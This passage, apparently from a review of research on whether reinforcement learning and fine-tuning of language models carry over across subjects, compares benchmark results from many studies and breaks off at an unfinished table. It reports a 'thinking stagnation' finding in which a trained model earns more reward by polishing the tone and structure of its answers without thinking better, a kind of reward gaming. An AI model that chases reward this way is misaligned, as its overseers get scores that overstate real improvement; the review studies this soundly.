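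Li and colleagues also tested how much the wording around a question matters. They trained the instruct model on Knights and Knaves puzzles with one standard prompt. The same trained model then solved 73.2% of the MATH problems with that prompt, but 1.8% with the prompt that Qwen models normally use. This difference is far larger than almost any transfer effect in these studies.

Answer format may also explain why Li's results on Zebra puzzles differ from those of Cheng and colleagues. They tested different models, both trained on mathematics from the same Qwen2.5-7B base. The model in Li's tests scored 21.5%, while the one in Cheng's scored only 1.0%. Cheng and colleagues gave partial credit for each puzzle, so filling in the grid at random should usually have scored more than 1.0%. The model they tested probably failed to give answers that the grader could read.

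Answer length can mislead in a similar way. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. For example, "Tweety can fly" follows from "Tweety is a bird" until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The problems are symbolic, so a program can work out which conclusions survive. The model's success rate on new problems of this kind rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, while its scores on 13 outside tests changed by between −0.8 and +5.4 points.

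The model's largest gains were 5.4 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5.3 points on the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench. It gained less on the tests most closely related to its training. It improved by 1.1 and 1.4 points on two tests of reasoning with explicit rules and exceptions, though it already scored above 92% on both. Its scores on two broader logic tests did not clearly change, although on one of them it got 2.0 points worse at yes-or-no questions about exceptions.

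Much of that improvement came from finishing more answers before the token limit, which is useful but isn't the same as reasoning better about science. The share of unfinished answers fell from 6.6% to 1.5% on GPQA Diamond and from 13.5% to 6.6% on LiveCodeBench. On questions the model finished both before and after training, the gains were only about 2 points, and the GPQA Diamond gain could be due to chance. Deveci and colleagues trained only one model once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

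### The starting model

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning should make format effects smaller, and an experiment in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fits this expectation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's base model on 14 million examples, then gave separate copies 400 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or tool use.

Of the 36 scores in subjects a copy had not trained on, 33 rose, and the largest fall was 0.7 points. Mathematics training raised the GPQA Diamond score from 42.7% to 58.5%, while science training raised it to only 53.8%. Training on following instructions raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 56.0% to 67.8%, although that skill has little to do with competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning apparently improves some abilities that are not specific to one subject. But the tool-use score changed by less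 than a point unless the copy had trained on using tools. Training in the other subjects included no practice at calling a tool and responding to the result.

Fine-tuning doesn't always prevent losses. The model in Hu and colleagues' own experiment had already been fine-tuned on R1's answers, and it still got worse outside mathematics. When they repeated the training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. They emphasise that the difference between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere was about 5 points for both models, but only Llama improved in other subjects.

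The heavy use of Qwen models is a further problem. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, while other model families showed a much weaker effect. A Qwen model that gets better at mathematics after training on puzzles may therefore have learned nothing from the puzzles. Researchers could check this by training another copy of the original model on the same puzzles with random rewards and comparing the results. In Stojanovski and colleagues' experiments, training on the same kinds of generated mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's MATH score by 9.7 points and a Llama model's by only 1.1.

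### Training on several subjects at once

Developers who want a broadly capable model can train on many subjects instead of relying on transfer from one. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on their six sets of 3,000 problems combined, and it did about as well in each subject as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. The combined model was trained on six times as many problems in total, but the subjects did not seem to interfere with each other.

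The choice of subjects can matter more than their number. In Li's experiments, training the base model on both mathematics and puzzles cut its average code score from 67.5% to 44.9%. Adding code prevented this drop and gave the best overall average, 56.6%, compared with 50.9% for the best pair of subjects. But puzzle scores were lower after training on all three subjects than after training on puzzles alone.

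Training on several kinds of task also seems to help models that answer questions about images. For *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 600,000 training examples in six categories, such as reading charts, interpreting scientific diagrams and counting objects. They report that training on a single category does not reliably help with the others. Training on all six raised scores in the five categories they compared by an average of 5.8 points, but the average gain fell to 4.9 points when they left out examples of general knowledge and recognition, such as naming the kind of bird in a photograph.

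Scores on the recognition tests rose 1.8 points with recognition training and 1.9 without it. Leaving out that training mainly affected charts and documents, where the gain fell from 8.6 points to 6.4. So recognition training may have helped the model read charts, while training on the other categories helped it with recognition as much as direct training did. Chance may account for some of these small differences. If they are real, training on one subject can help with another as part of a mixture, even when training on that subject alone doesn't carry over.

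*To Mix or To Merge* reports a similar result for tool use. Training on mathematics, coding or science alone had almost no effect on tool use. But a model trained on all five subjects, including tool use, scored 60.7% on the tool-use test, slightly above the 59.1% of the model trained only on tool use. A model may need some direct practice at a task before skills from other subjects help, though the combined model also trained for longer, which could explain its higher score.

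### From small open models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Size alone changed the results little within that range. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in their training subjects but did not improve correspondingly in other subjects. Zhu and colleagues warn that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger than the one they used.

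Frontier developers also train for much longer. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened as training went on, then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to the model seeing the same problems repeatedly, so the gap might keep widening for a company with a steady supply of new problems.

Other differences should make transfer easier in frontier models. Their pre-training is broader, so fewer subjects are unfamiliar to them, which should help if Cheng's explanation is right. They have usually been fine-tuned extensively, so a change of format is less likely to look like a gain or loss in ability. They also train on many subjects together, and a model trained heavily on both mathematics and coding is unlikely to get worse at coding, as a 7-billion-parameter model did when trained on mathematics alone. The size of the gains in these experiments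 is therefore a poor guide to frontier models. The weak transfer to tool use is more likely to hold for them, because mathematics problems give a model of any size no practice at using tools.

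## Does it help with open-ended tasks that have no answer key?

Training on mathematics can make a model better at open-ended conversation, but much of the improvement seems to come from learning to give a proper answer at all. Base models improve a lot after RLVR on mathematics, while models that can already hold a conversation improve much less or not at all. For both kinds of model, training on open-ended prompts with a reward model works better.

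### Separating the prompts from the reward

Yin and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this question. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, using the same algorithm (PPO) and 5,000 prompts for each copy. The copies differed only in the source of their prompts and the type of reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

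For the mathematics and web questions, the researchers trained one copy of the model with a verifier and another with a reward model that never saw the reference answers. Only the reward model could score responses to the chat requests.

Two tests measured conversation. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an early version of GPT-4. MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH. All scores are percentages.

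| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
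| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Dividing the gain from mathematics RLVR by the gain from direct training on chat gives a measure of transfer:

AlpacaEval 2: (29.9 − 4.3) ÷ (61.2 − 4.3) = 25.6 ÷ 56.9, or about 45%

Arena-Hard: (64.2 − 26.5) ÷ (79.4 − 26.5) = 37.7 ÷ 52.9, or about 71%

So a model trained only on mathematics problems got roughly half to three-quarters of the benefit of training on conversation. (The spillover ratio would be over 5,000% on AlpacaEval, because the base model started so close to zero.) Part of the reason the figure is higher for Arena-Hard may be that some of its questions resemble the training problems. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) notes that a later version of the test contains a lot of mathematics and coding, though the version that Yin and colleagues used may not.

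These percentages also depend on how much chat training the comparison uses. With 1,000 chat prompts instead of 5,000, the chat-trained model scored only 34.8 on AlpacaEval, and mathematics RLVR would have produced 84% of the gain from chat training. With more than 5,000 prompts, the share would probably fall below 45%, since the chat-trained model was still improving. The mathematics model had almost stopped improving, scoring 27.2 after five passes through its problems, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. More varied questions don't seem to remove this limit, since General-Reasoner, a model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3.

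Training on the 1,000 chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score more than training on 5,000 mathematics problems did, so the sample multiplier at this level of performance is above 5.

Both the prompts and the reward limit the gains. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems, but 12.7 when they were web questions. A reward model can favour a clearer or more complete explanation, but two correct solutions to a competition problem may be about equally clear and complete.

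### Chat training also helps with mathematics

The model trained on chat scored 79.2% on MATH500, almost the same as the 79.8% of the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. Only 4.4% of the chat model's training prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The chat model also did about as well on HumanEval, the programming test (82.3% against 82.9%), and slightly better on a set of olympiad problems (43.6% against 41.3%). The mathematics model did slightly better on the AIME (14.3% against 11.7%), where the base model had scored 7.7%.

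Better formatting explains little of this. Yin and colleagues sorted the mistakes on MATH500 and found that chat training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, while answers with correct reasoning in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%. They suggest that a good reward model may give higher scores to correct reasoning. The base model may also have needed only a little training of almost any kind to use abilities it already had, since 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise its MATH500 score to 76.4%.

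*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives some support from a longer training process. Its developers trained a model with 8 billion weights using RLHF before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The RLHF stage raised accuracy on programming problems at every level of difficulty and made the model's reasoning much shorter. The shorter reasoning could account for some of the gain, if the model had previously reached its length limit before finishing some problems.

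These results don't show that chat training could replace RLVR for difficult mathematics. The models in Yin's experiment wrote short solutions, typically about 500 tokens on MATH500, and trained for only a few hours. R1-Zero, which trained for far longer, made a much larger gain on the AIME. The two kinds of training seem interchangeable for the first, easy gains, but Yin's experiment was too short to show whether that would hold with longer training.

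### How much of the gain is learning to converse?

A base model often fails to end its answer. In Yin's experiment, 25.6% of the base model's answers on Arena-Hard reached the 4,096-token limit. After RLVR on mathematics, 3.2% did. A judge will usually prefer an answer that ends properly, whether or not the model has become better at giving advice.

The timing of the gains fits this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model had made about half of its eventual gain on MATH500, but its AlpacaEval score was only 3.0. By the fifth pass, its AlpacaEval score had risen to 27.2 and its HumanEval score had risen from 7.3% to 81.1%. The researchers attribute such low early scores mostly to models not having learned the response format. Because the 74-point gain in programming came from a few more passes through mathematics problems, the model almost certainly already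 knew how to program.

A fairer test of transfer starts with a model that can already converse. The table compares the effect of RLVR on base models and on models with earlier conversational training. The first four rows come from Yin and colleagues and the last from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek used a different test setup, so its scores can only be compared with each other.

| Starting model | RLVR on | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
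|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | mathematics | 4.3 → 29.9 | 26.5 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | mathematics | 14.2 → 35.6 | 45.6 → 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | mathematics | 20.8 → 23.3 | 26.0 → 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after chat training | mathematics | 61.2 → 52.2 | 79.4 → 80.2 |
| R1 after its first SFT stage | reasoning tasks | 50.1 → 55.8 | 77.0 → 73.2 |

The two base models gained more than 20 points on both tests. The other three gained at most 5.7 points on either test, and two of them got worse on one. Chat training raised the Llama model's scores to 35.1 and 45.9, and mathematics RLVR gave only 17% of that gain on AlpacaEval and 6% on Arena-Hard. The Llama result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the model's MATH500 score rose by only 3.2 points, so it had not learned much that could transfer.

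This objection doesn't apply to R1, because the same stage of training raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, and R1 has 671 billion weights, far more than the other models here. Even so, its AlpacaEval score rose by less than 6 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. R1's final stage of training, which included preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek concluded that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning had a limited effect on tests of user preference.

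### Can the judges be trusted?

Model judges produced all of these conversation scores, so a different judge might give different results. Yin and colleagues first used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, then repeated part of the comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model still beat the mathematics model, but its lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Gemini did not score the base model, so the 45% and 71% shares depend only on Qwen's scores.

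Longer answers don't explain the results either. The mathematics model wrote shorter AlpacaEval answers than the base model, with a median of about 440 tokens compared with 668. The chat model wrote longer ones, with a median of 729, but adjusting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting lowered its score only from 79.4 to 77.0, and the mathematics model's from 64.2 to 62.8.

The reward model and the judge models may also have similar preferences, a bias that is harder to rule out. Chat training could then teach a model to match those preferences as well as to give better answers. If so, the direct gain is inflated, and mathematics RLVR has a larger share of the real improvement than the calculation suggests. Checking this would require people, preferably experts in the subject, to compare the answers.

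### Better thinking or better answers?

A judge who sees only a reasoning model's final answer can't tell whether the thinking or the answer has improved. *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA* (Li, Pang and Yu, 2026) introduces a way to separate the two, called cross-generation evaluation. One model writes the thinking, and a second model receives it as the beginning of its own response and writes the answer. Good thinking should improve the answer regardless of which model writes it.

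They tried this with Qwen3 models of three sizes, on the hardest MATH problems and on AlpacaEval. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

| Who thinks | Who answers | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model | 1.7B model | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B model | 1.7B model | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| 1.7B model | 8B model | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| 8B model | 8B model | 83.5% | 67.7% |

In mathematics, results depended almost entirely on which model did the thinking. The small model did nearly as well as the large one when it could use the large model's thinking, and the large model did no better than the small one when it had to use the small model's thinking. On general questions, the choice of answering model mattered more. The researchers concluded that the thinking that models learn through RLVR is much less useful for general questions, which need their own training.

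The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. It compares large models with small ones, not models before and after RLVR, and a large model also knows more facts and writes better. The large model's thinking did help on general questions, raising the small model's score by 10.6 points, about half of the gap between the two models.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues did compare a model before and after training, but they trained it on general questions with a reward model. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions from many professions, and its average reward rose from 0.1842 to 0.2182. When the trained model did the thinking and the original model answered, the reward was 0.1849, a rise equal to 2% of the full gain. When the original model did the thinking and the trained model answered, the reward was 0.2148, or 90% of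 the gain. So the model had learned to write answers that scored better without learning to think better, which the researchers call "thinking stagnation."

The researchers attribute this to open-ended questions offering easier ways to earn reward than better thinking. In mathematics, a model that reasons its way to the wrong number will almost always give the wrong answer. When the researchers sampled eight answers after each piece of thinking on MATH problems, on average fewer than 5% of the answers differed in correctness from the majority. On ExpertQA, the reward usually varied more between answers that followed the same thinking than between different pieces of thinking. A model can therefore raise its score by changing the tone or structure of its answer, so training puts little pressure on the model to improve its thinking.

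The contrast with mathematics is less sharp than this suggests. After RLVR on MATH problems, the same small model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 64.2%. Accuracy was 62.6% when the original model answered using the trained model's thinking, and 62.5% when the trained model answered using the original model's thinking, so thinking and answering improved about equally. Thinking also stagnated less in another model, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Its reward on ExpertQA rose by 25.4% in total and by 11.4% with new thinking alone.

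The reward model may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues used one called ArmoRM for both training and scoring. When Bhaskar and colleagues used ArmoRM, their model averaged 14.8 on three chat tests, compared with 35.4 with their usual reward model. A better reward model might give higher scores to responses that improved because of better thinking.

Bhaskar and colleagues also found that thinking can help a good deal with conversation when the model is trained for conversation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts with a reward model, once with thinking before each answer and once without. The version with thinking scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval, and the version without it scored 45.6. In a similar comparison, human evaluators also preferred a model trained with thinking to one trained without it.

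Li and colleagues' remedy, START, trains the model in two stages. In the first, only the tokens in the thinking update the model, so it can't raise its reward just by polishing its answers. The second stage trains the thinking and the answers together. On ExpertQA, the resulting model beat the ordinarily trained one in 59% of comparisons, though its average reward was only slightly higher (0.2201 against 0.2182). When thinking, it also considered the user's needs in 90% of cases, against 55% with ordinary training. Asked about the rights of an accused person, for example, it considered that the user might be a student and planned to avoid jargon.

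The separation isn't complete, because the same weights produce both the thinking and the answer. After the first stage, the trained model wrote better answers even when given the original model's thinking, and this accounted for slightly more of the improvement than the new thinking did.

No experiment in the paper directly tests the claim in its title. A direct test would be to train a model with RLVR on mathematics, have it think about general questions before and after the training, and give both sets of thinking to the same answering model. Without that test, the results support the narrower claim that small models don't reliably learn to think better about general questions, even when they train on those questions.

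### Creative writing

The evidence on creative writing is mixed. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their own models, trained on chat, with models other groups had trained on mathematics. On four tests of chat and creative writing, the mathematics models' average scores ranged from 8.2 to 37.4, and the chat models' from 42.4 to 54.1. They concluded that reasoning skills from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) do not generalise well to open-ended tasks.

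But this shows only that direct training works better than transfer. Three of the four mathematics models had also learned mainly by imitating a reasoning model's answers, not through RLVR. The exception was SimpleRL-Zoo, which its developers made by giving the Qwen2.5-7B base model RLVR on mathematics. Bhaskar and colleagues tested that base model too, and trained it on chat themselves, which allows a rough comparison:

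| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| After chat training with thinking | 54.0 | 54.0 |

On AlpacaEval, RLVR on mathematics produced 62% of the gain from direct reinforcement learning, and in creative writing it produced almost all of the gain. As in Yin's experiment, the model had probably learned to produce a complete response rather than to write stories. The same base model scored 69.5 in creative writing after SFT on a few thousand example responses with thinking, so both kinds of reinforcement learning left it far short of what it could do.

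Reasoning at length adds little to the writing of models that already write well. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised its score on MATH500 from 86.8 to 96.4, but on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, only from 71.2 to 71.8. In its thinking, the model often checked its work and fixed mistakes when doing mathematics, but when writing it mostly planned and almost never checked or revised.

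This looks like a failure to transfer a habit, because the model could check its work in another setting. Checking would help with writing too, since a report can contain repetition or factual errors that are not matters of taste. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples in which the reasoning included criticizing and revising a draft, which raised its WritingBench score to 80.7. Fine-tuning on reasoning copied from another model, without these revisions, raised it to 78.8. Most of the gain therefore came from training directly on writing, and the revisions added about two points.

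Training on a graded task that resembles creative work may transfer better than training on mathematics. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) used RLVR on Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue that links several other words. A model with 8 billion weights became more creative on the paper's tests, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 80% to 67%, a drop of about four problems on a test with only 30. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights showed no consistent gain in creativity, although the smallest improved at mathematics.

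### Medical advice

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on multiple-choice medical exam questions, which a program can grade, and patients' questions, which it can't. A model graded the answers to patients' questions against rubrics, which list the points a good answer should cover. The team measured the quality of the trained model's advice with HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians.

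Training only on the exam questions produced strong exam results but improved the open-ended answers only slightly. This result is less encouraging than Yin's, even though both experiments started from a Qwen3 base model. One likely reason is that HealthBench scores answers on specific medical content, so a model gets less credit for simply being clear and orderly. Exam training also rewards choosing the right letter, while a patient needs to know what to do next and when to see a doctor.

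But a model trained on both the exam questions and the open-ended questions gave better open-ended answers than one trained on the open-ended questions alone. Chen and colleagues think that the exam questions strengthen medical reasoning and that the model learns from the rubrics how to use it in an answer. This would fit the earlier results on tool use, where training in other subjects seemed to help only once the model had some direct practice. The mixture also contained more training examples, which may have helped too.

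## Does fine-tuning on small curated datasets carry over as well?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred to a few thousand well-chosen examples can improve a language model a lot, mostly by bringing out abilities it already has (elicitation). Whether the improvement carries over to other tasks depends on the examples and on how long the training lasts. Models trained briefly to imitate long mathematics solutions often get worse at following instructions, but longer training on good solutions can help in many subjects. Small datasets could be especially useful for tasks that cannot be graded automatically, because experts can grade only a limited number of answers.

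### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Meta base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with good answers, and used no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote another 200 themselves. When people compared answers to 300 new prompts, they rated the resulting model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They rated it at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

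Zhou and colleagues explain this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their best evidence comes from conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had only one exchange, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns in conversations with people. After the researchers added 30 example conversations, far too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, a retrained version failed in only 1 of 46 turns.

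The training also seemed to carry over to new kinds of request. The researchers graded by hand the answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as one asking for a stand-up routine about an electricity company. They rated 45% of these answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a sample of mostly familiar requests. The samples are small, but the tasks are open-ended.

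With a smaller model, using 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not change the quality of the answers, but filtering out poor examples improved it. Later research mostly agrees about style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews studies in which a narrow set of stylistic words accounts for much of the difference between base models and chat models, but argues that reasoning may not be so superficial.

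In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model write out its thinking and an answer for each. They then removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

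| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with "budget forcing" | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's 32B model, fine-tuned on R1's answers | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Budget forcing makes the model think longer. When the model would otherwise stop thinking, the software adds the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its own mistake.

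Only 53.6% of the solutions in the 1,000 examples were correct, so the model was probably learning how to work through a problem more than particular facts. Training on all 59,000 questions gave little further benefit. But the DeepSeek model, trained on 800 times as many examples, solved about five more of the 30 AIME problems than s1 with budget forcing, so fine-tuning can bring out more than it did with 1,000 examples.

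LIMO ("less is more for reasoning", named after LIMA), another model from early 2025, started from the same Qwen model and used about 800 mathematics examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from such results that reasoning ability is latent in the pre-trained weights. The s1 result alone doesn't quite establish this, because Alibaba had already fine-tuned the starting model and each example contained a long stretch of another model's reasoning, which could have taught new techniques. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites stronger evidence. In one experiment, even 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, though they could have taught little except the form of an answer.

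### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba built for mathematics, repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems.

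One of the problems they used was to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model could already do every step except the last, a cube root, and the answer key was slightly wrong (12.8, when the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7). The model soon got the problem right almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand more training steps. By the end, its solutions to the sail problem were full of multilingual gibberish, but it still answered test questions normally.

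Much of the gain came from formatting. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving any answer the grader could read, right or wrong, its MATH500 score rose to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem raised it to 72.8%. So about 80% of the MATH500 gain required no information about which answers were correct. The average share across six mathematics tests was about two-thirds.

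Including the solved sail problem in the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 59.0%. For the 7-billion-weight version of the model, the same prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on the problem. These gains show that the model already had the ability before training on the problem.

Gains were smaller for models with less untapped ability. Training on the sail problem raised the MATH500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 5 points. The score of a Qwen mathematics model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions rose from 73.4% to 74.6%.

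Some gains carried over outside mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised the small Qwen model's accuracy on easy school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. Better formatting could explain much of the gain, at least in the first case, since 48.0% is low for easy multiple-choice questions.

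### Imitating solutions or finding them

Whether SFT and reinforcement learning carry over equally well is the main question in Huan and colleagues' study. They first compared more than 20 open reasoning models using the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain in other subjects by its gain in mathematics. These are some of the results:

| Model | Method | Started from | Index: other reasoning | Index: non-reasoning |
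|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7B | SFT | instruct model | −25.3 | −166.3 |
| s1.1, 32B | SFT | instruct model | 13.4 | −36.8 |
| LIMO, 32B | SFT | instruct model | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| General-Reasoner, 14B | SFT | base model | 147.7 | −56.6 |
| General-Reasoner, 14B | reinforcement | base model | 262.9 | 38.9 |
| SimpleRL, 7B | reinforcement | base model | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| DAPO, 32B | reinforcement | base model | 15.8 | −6.8 |

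*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the s1.1 models as a later version of s1, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's. The non-reasoning tests cover conversation about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and recognising made-up facts.

All nine SFT models with a listed index got worse on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six reinforcement learning models improved. But the comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because all six of those models started from base models, which have more room to improve on these tests, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruct models, which have more to lose. LIMO did about as well as DAPO on both indices, so fine-tuning on a small curated dataset doesn't always carry over worse than reinforcement learning.

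Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 47,000 mathematics problems, which is not a small dataset. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers, and the other two to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. The solutions included the larger model's long thinking for one of these copies but not for the other.

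| Test | Before | Reinforcement | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, average of four tests** | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
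| **Other reasoning, average** | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% | 44.1% |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% | 66.1% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| **Non-reasoning, average** | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% | 29.0% |

(The averages for other reasoning are recalculated from the four scores, because the paper gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning, which doesn't match them.)

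Reinforcement learning improved every score. SFT with thinking did nearly as well in mathematics and science, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse on all four non-reasoning tests.

Some of that damage is probably to the form of the answers. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up information, so guessing should give a score of about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the grader usually couldn't find an answer, perhaps because the model was still writing out its reasoning. Such a model would annoy users, but it may still be able to recognise made-up information.

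### Drift as an explanation

Huan and colleagues suggest that SFT carries over badly because it changes the model too much. To measure this, they gave the same questions to the model before and after training and recorded the numbers inside each layer of the network. They then reduced these to two dimensions and calculated the distance between the average position before and after training:

drift = ‖z_after − z_before‖

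Here z is the average position over all the layers.

| Questions | Reinforcement | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Other reasoning | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Non-reasoning | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning caused the least drift on every kind of question. But on the non-reasoning questions it caused almost as much drift as SFT with thinking, even though the RL model scored 53.2% on those tests and the SFT model scored 21.1%. Drift doesn't explain the differences among the released models well either. On the non-reasoning tests, s1.1-32B and LIMO both drifted by 7.5, but s1.1-32B's score fell far more.

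The changes in word choice fit the explanation better. Huan and colleagues measured them with KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. On the instruction-following test, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT without thinking. They also checked how highly the original model ranked each word that the trained model chose. On average, the ranking differed by 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 after SFT without thinking.

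One of their examples is a request for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the response, and SFT changed 158, including many repetitions of "Wait". The SFT model had learned to deliberate even when the task didn't require it. Its response was also much longer, which by itself would raise the count.

A plausible reason for this difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it usually makes small changes, while SFT can push the model towards sentences it would almost never have written. In a 2026 version of the study, Huan and colleagues identify training on the model's own answers as the important factor, because it transfers better whether the method is reinforcement learning or supervised learning. A developer might therefore avoid some of the damage by having the model write many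 answers and fine-tuning it on the ones experts approve.

### Longer training and better examples

SFT carries over much better when training lasts longer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, their results resembled those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. By the eighth pass, most of the other scores had recovered and risen above their starting points.

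They also tested whether it is better to see more examples or to see the same ones repeatedly. All three trained models in this table received 640 updates, though the last one used larger batches:

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval (reward model's score) |
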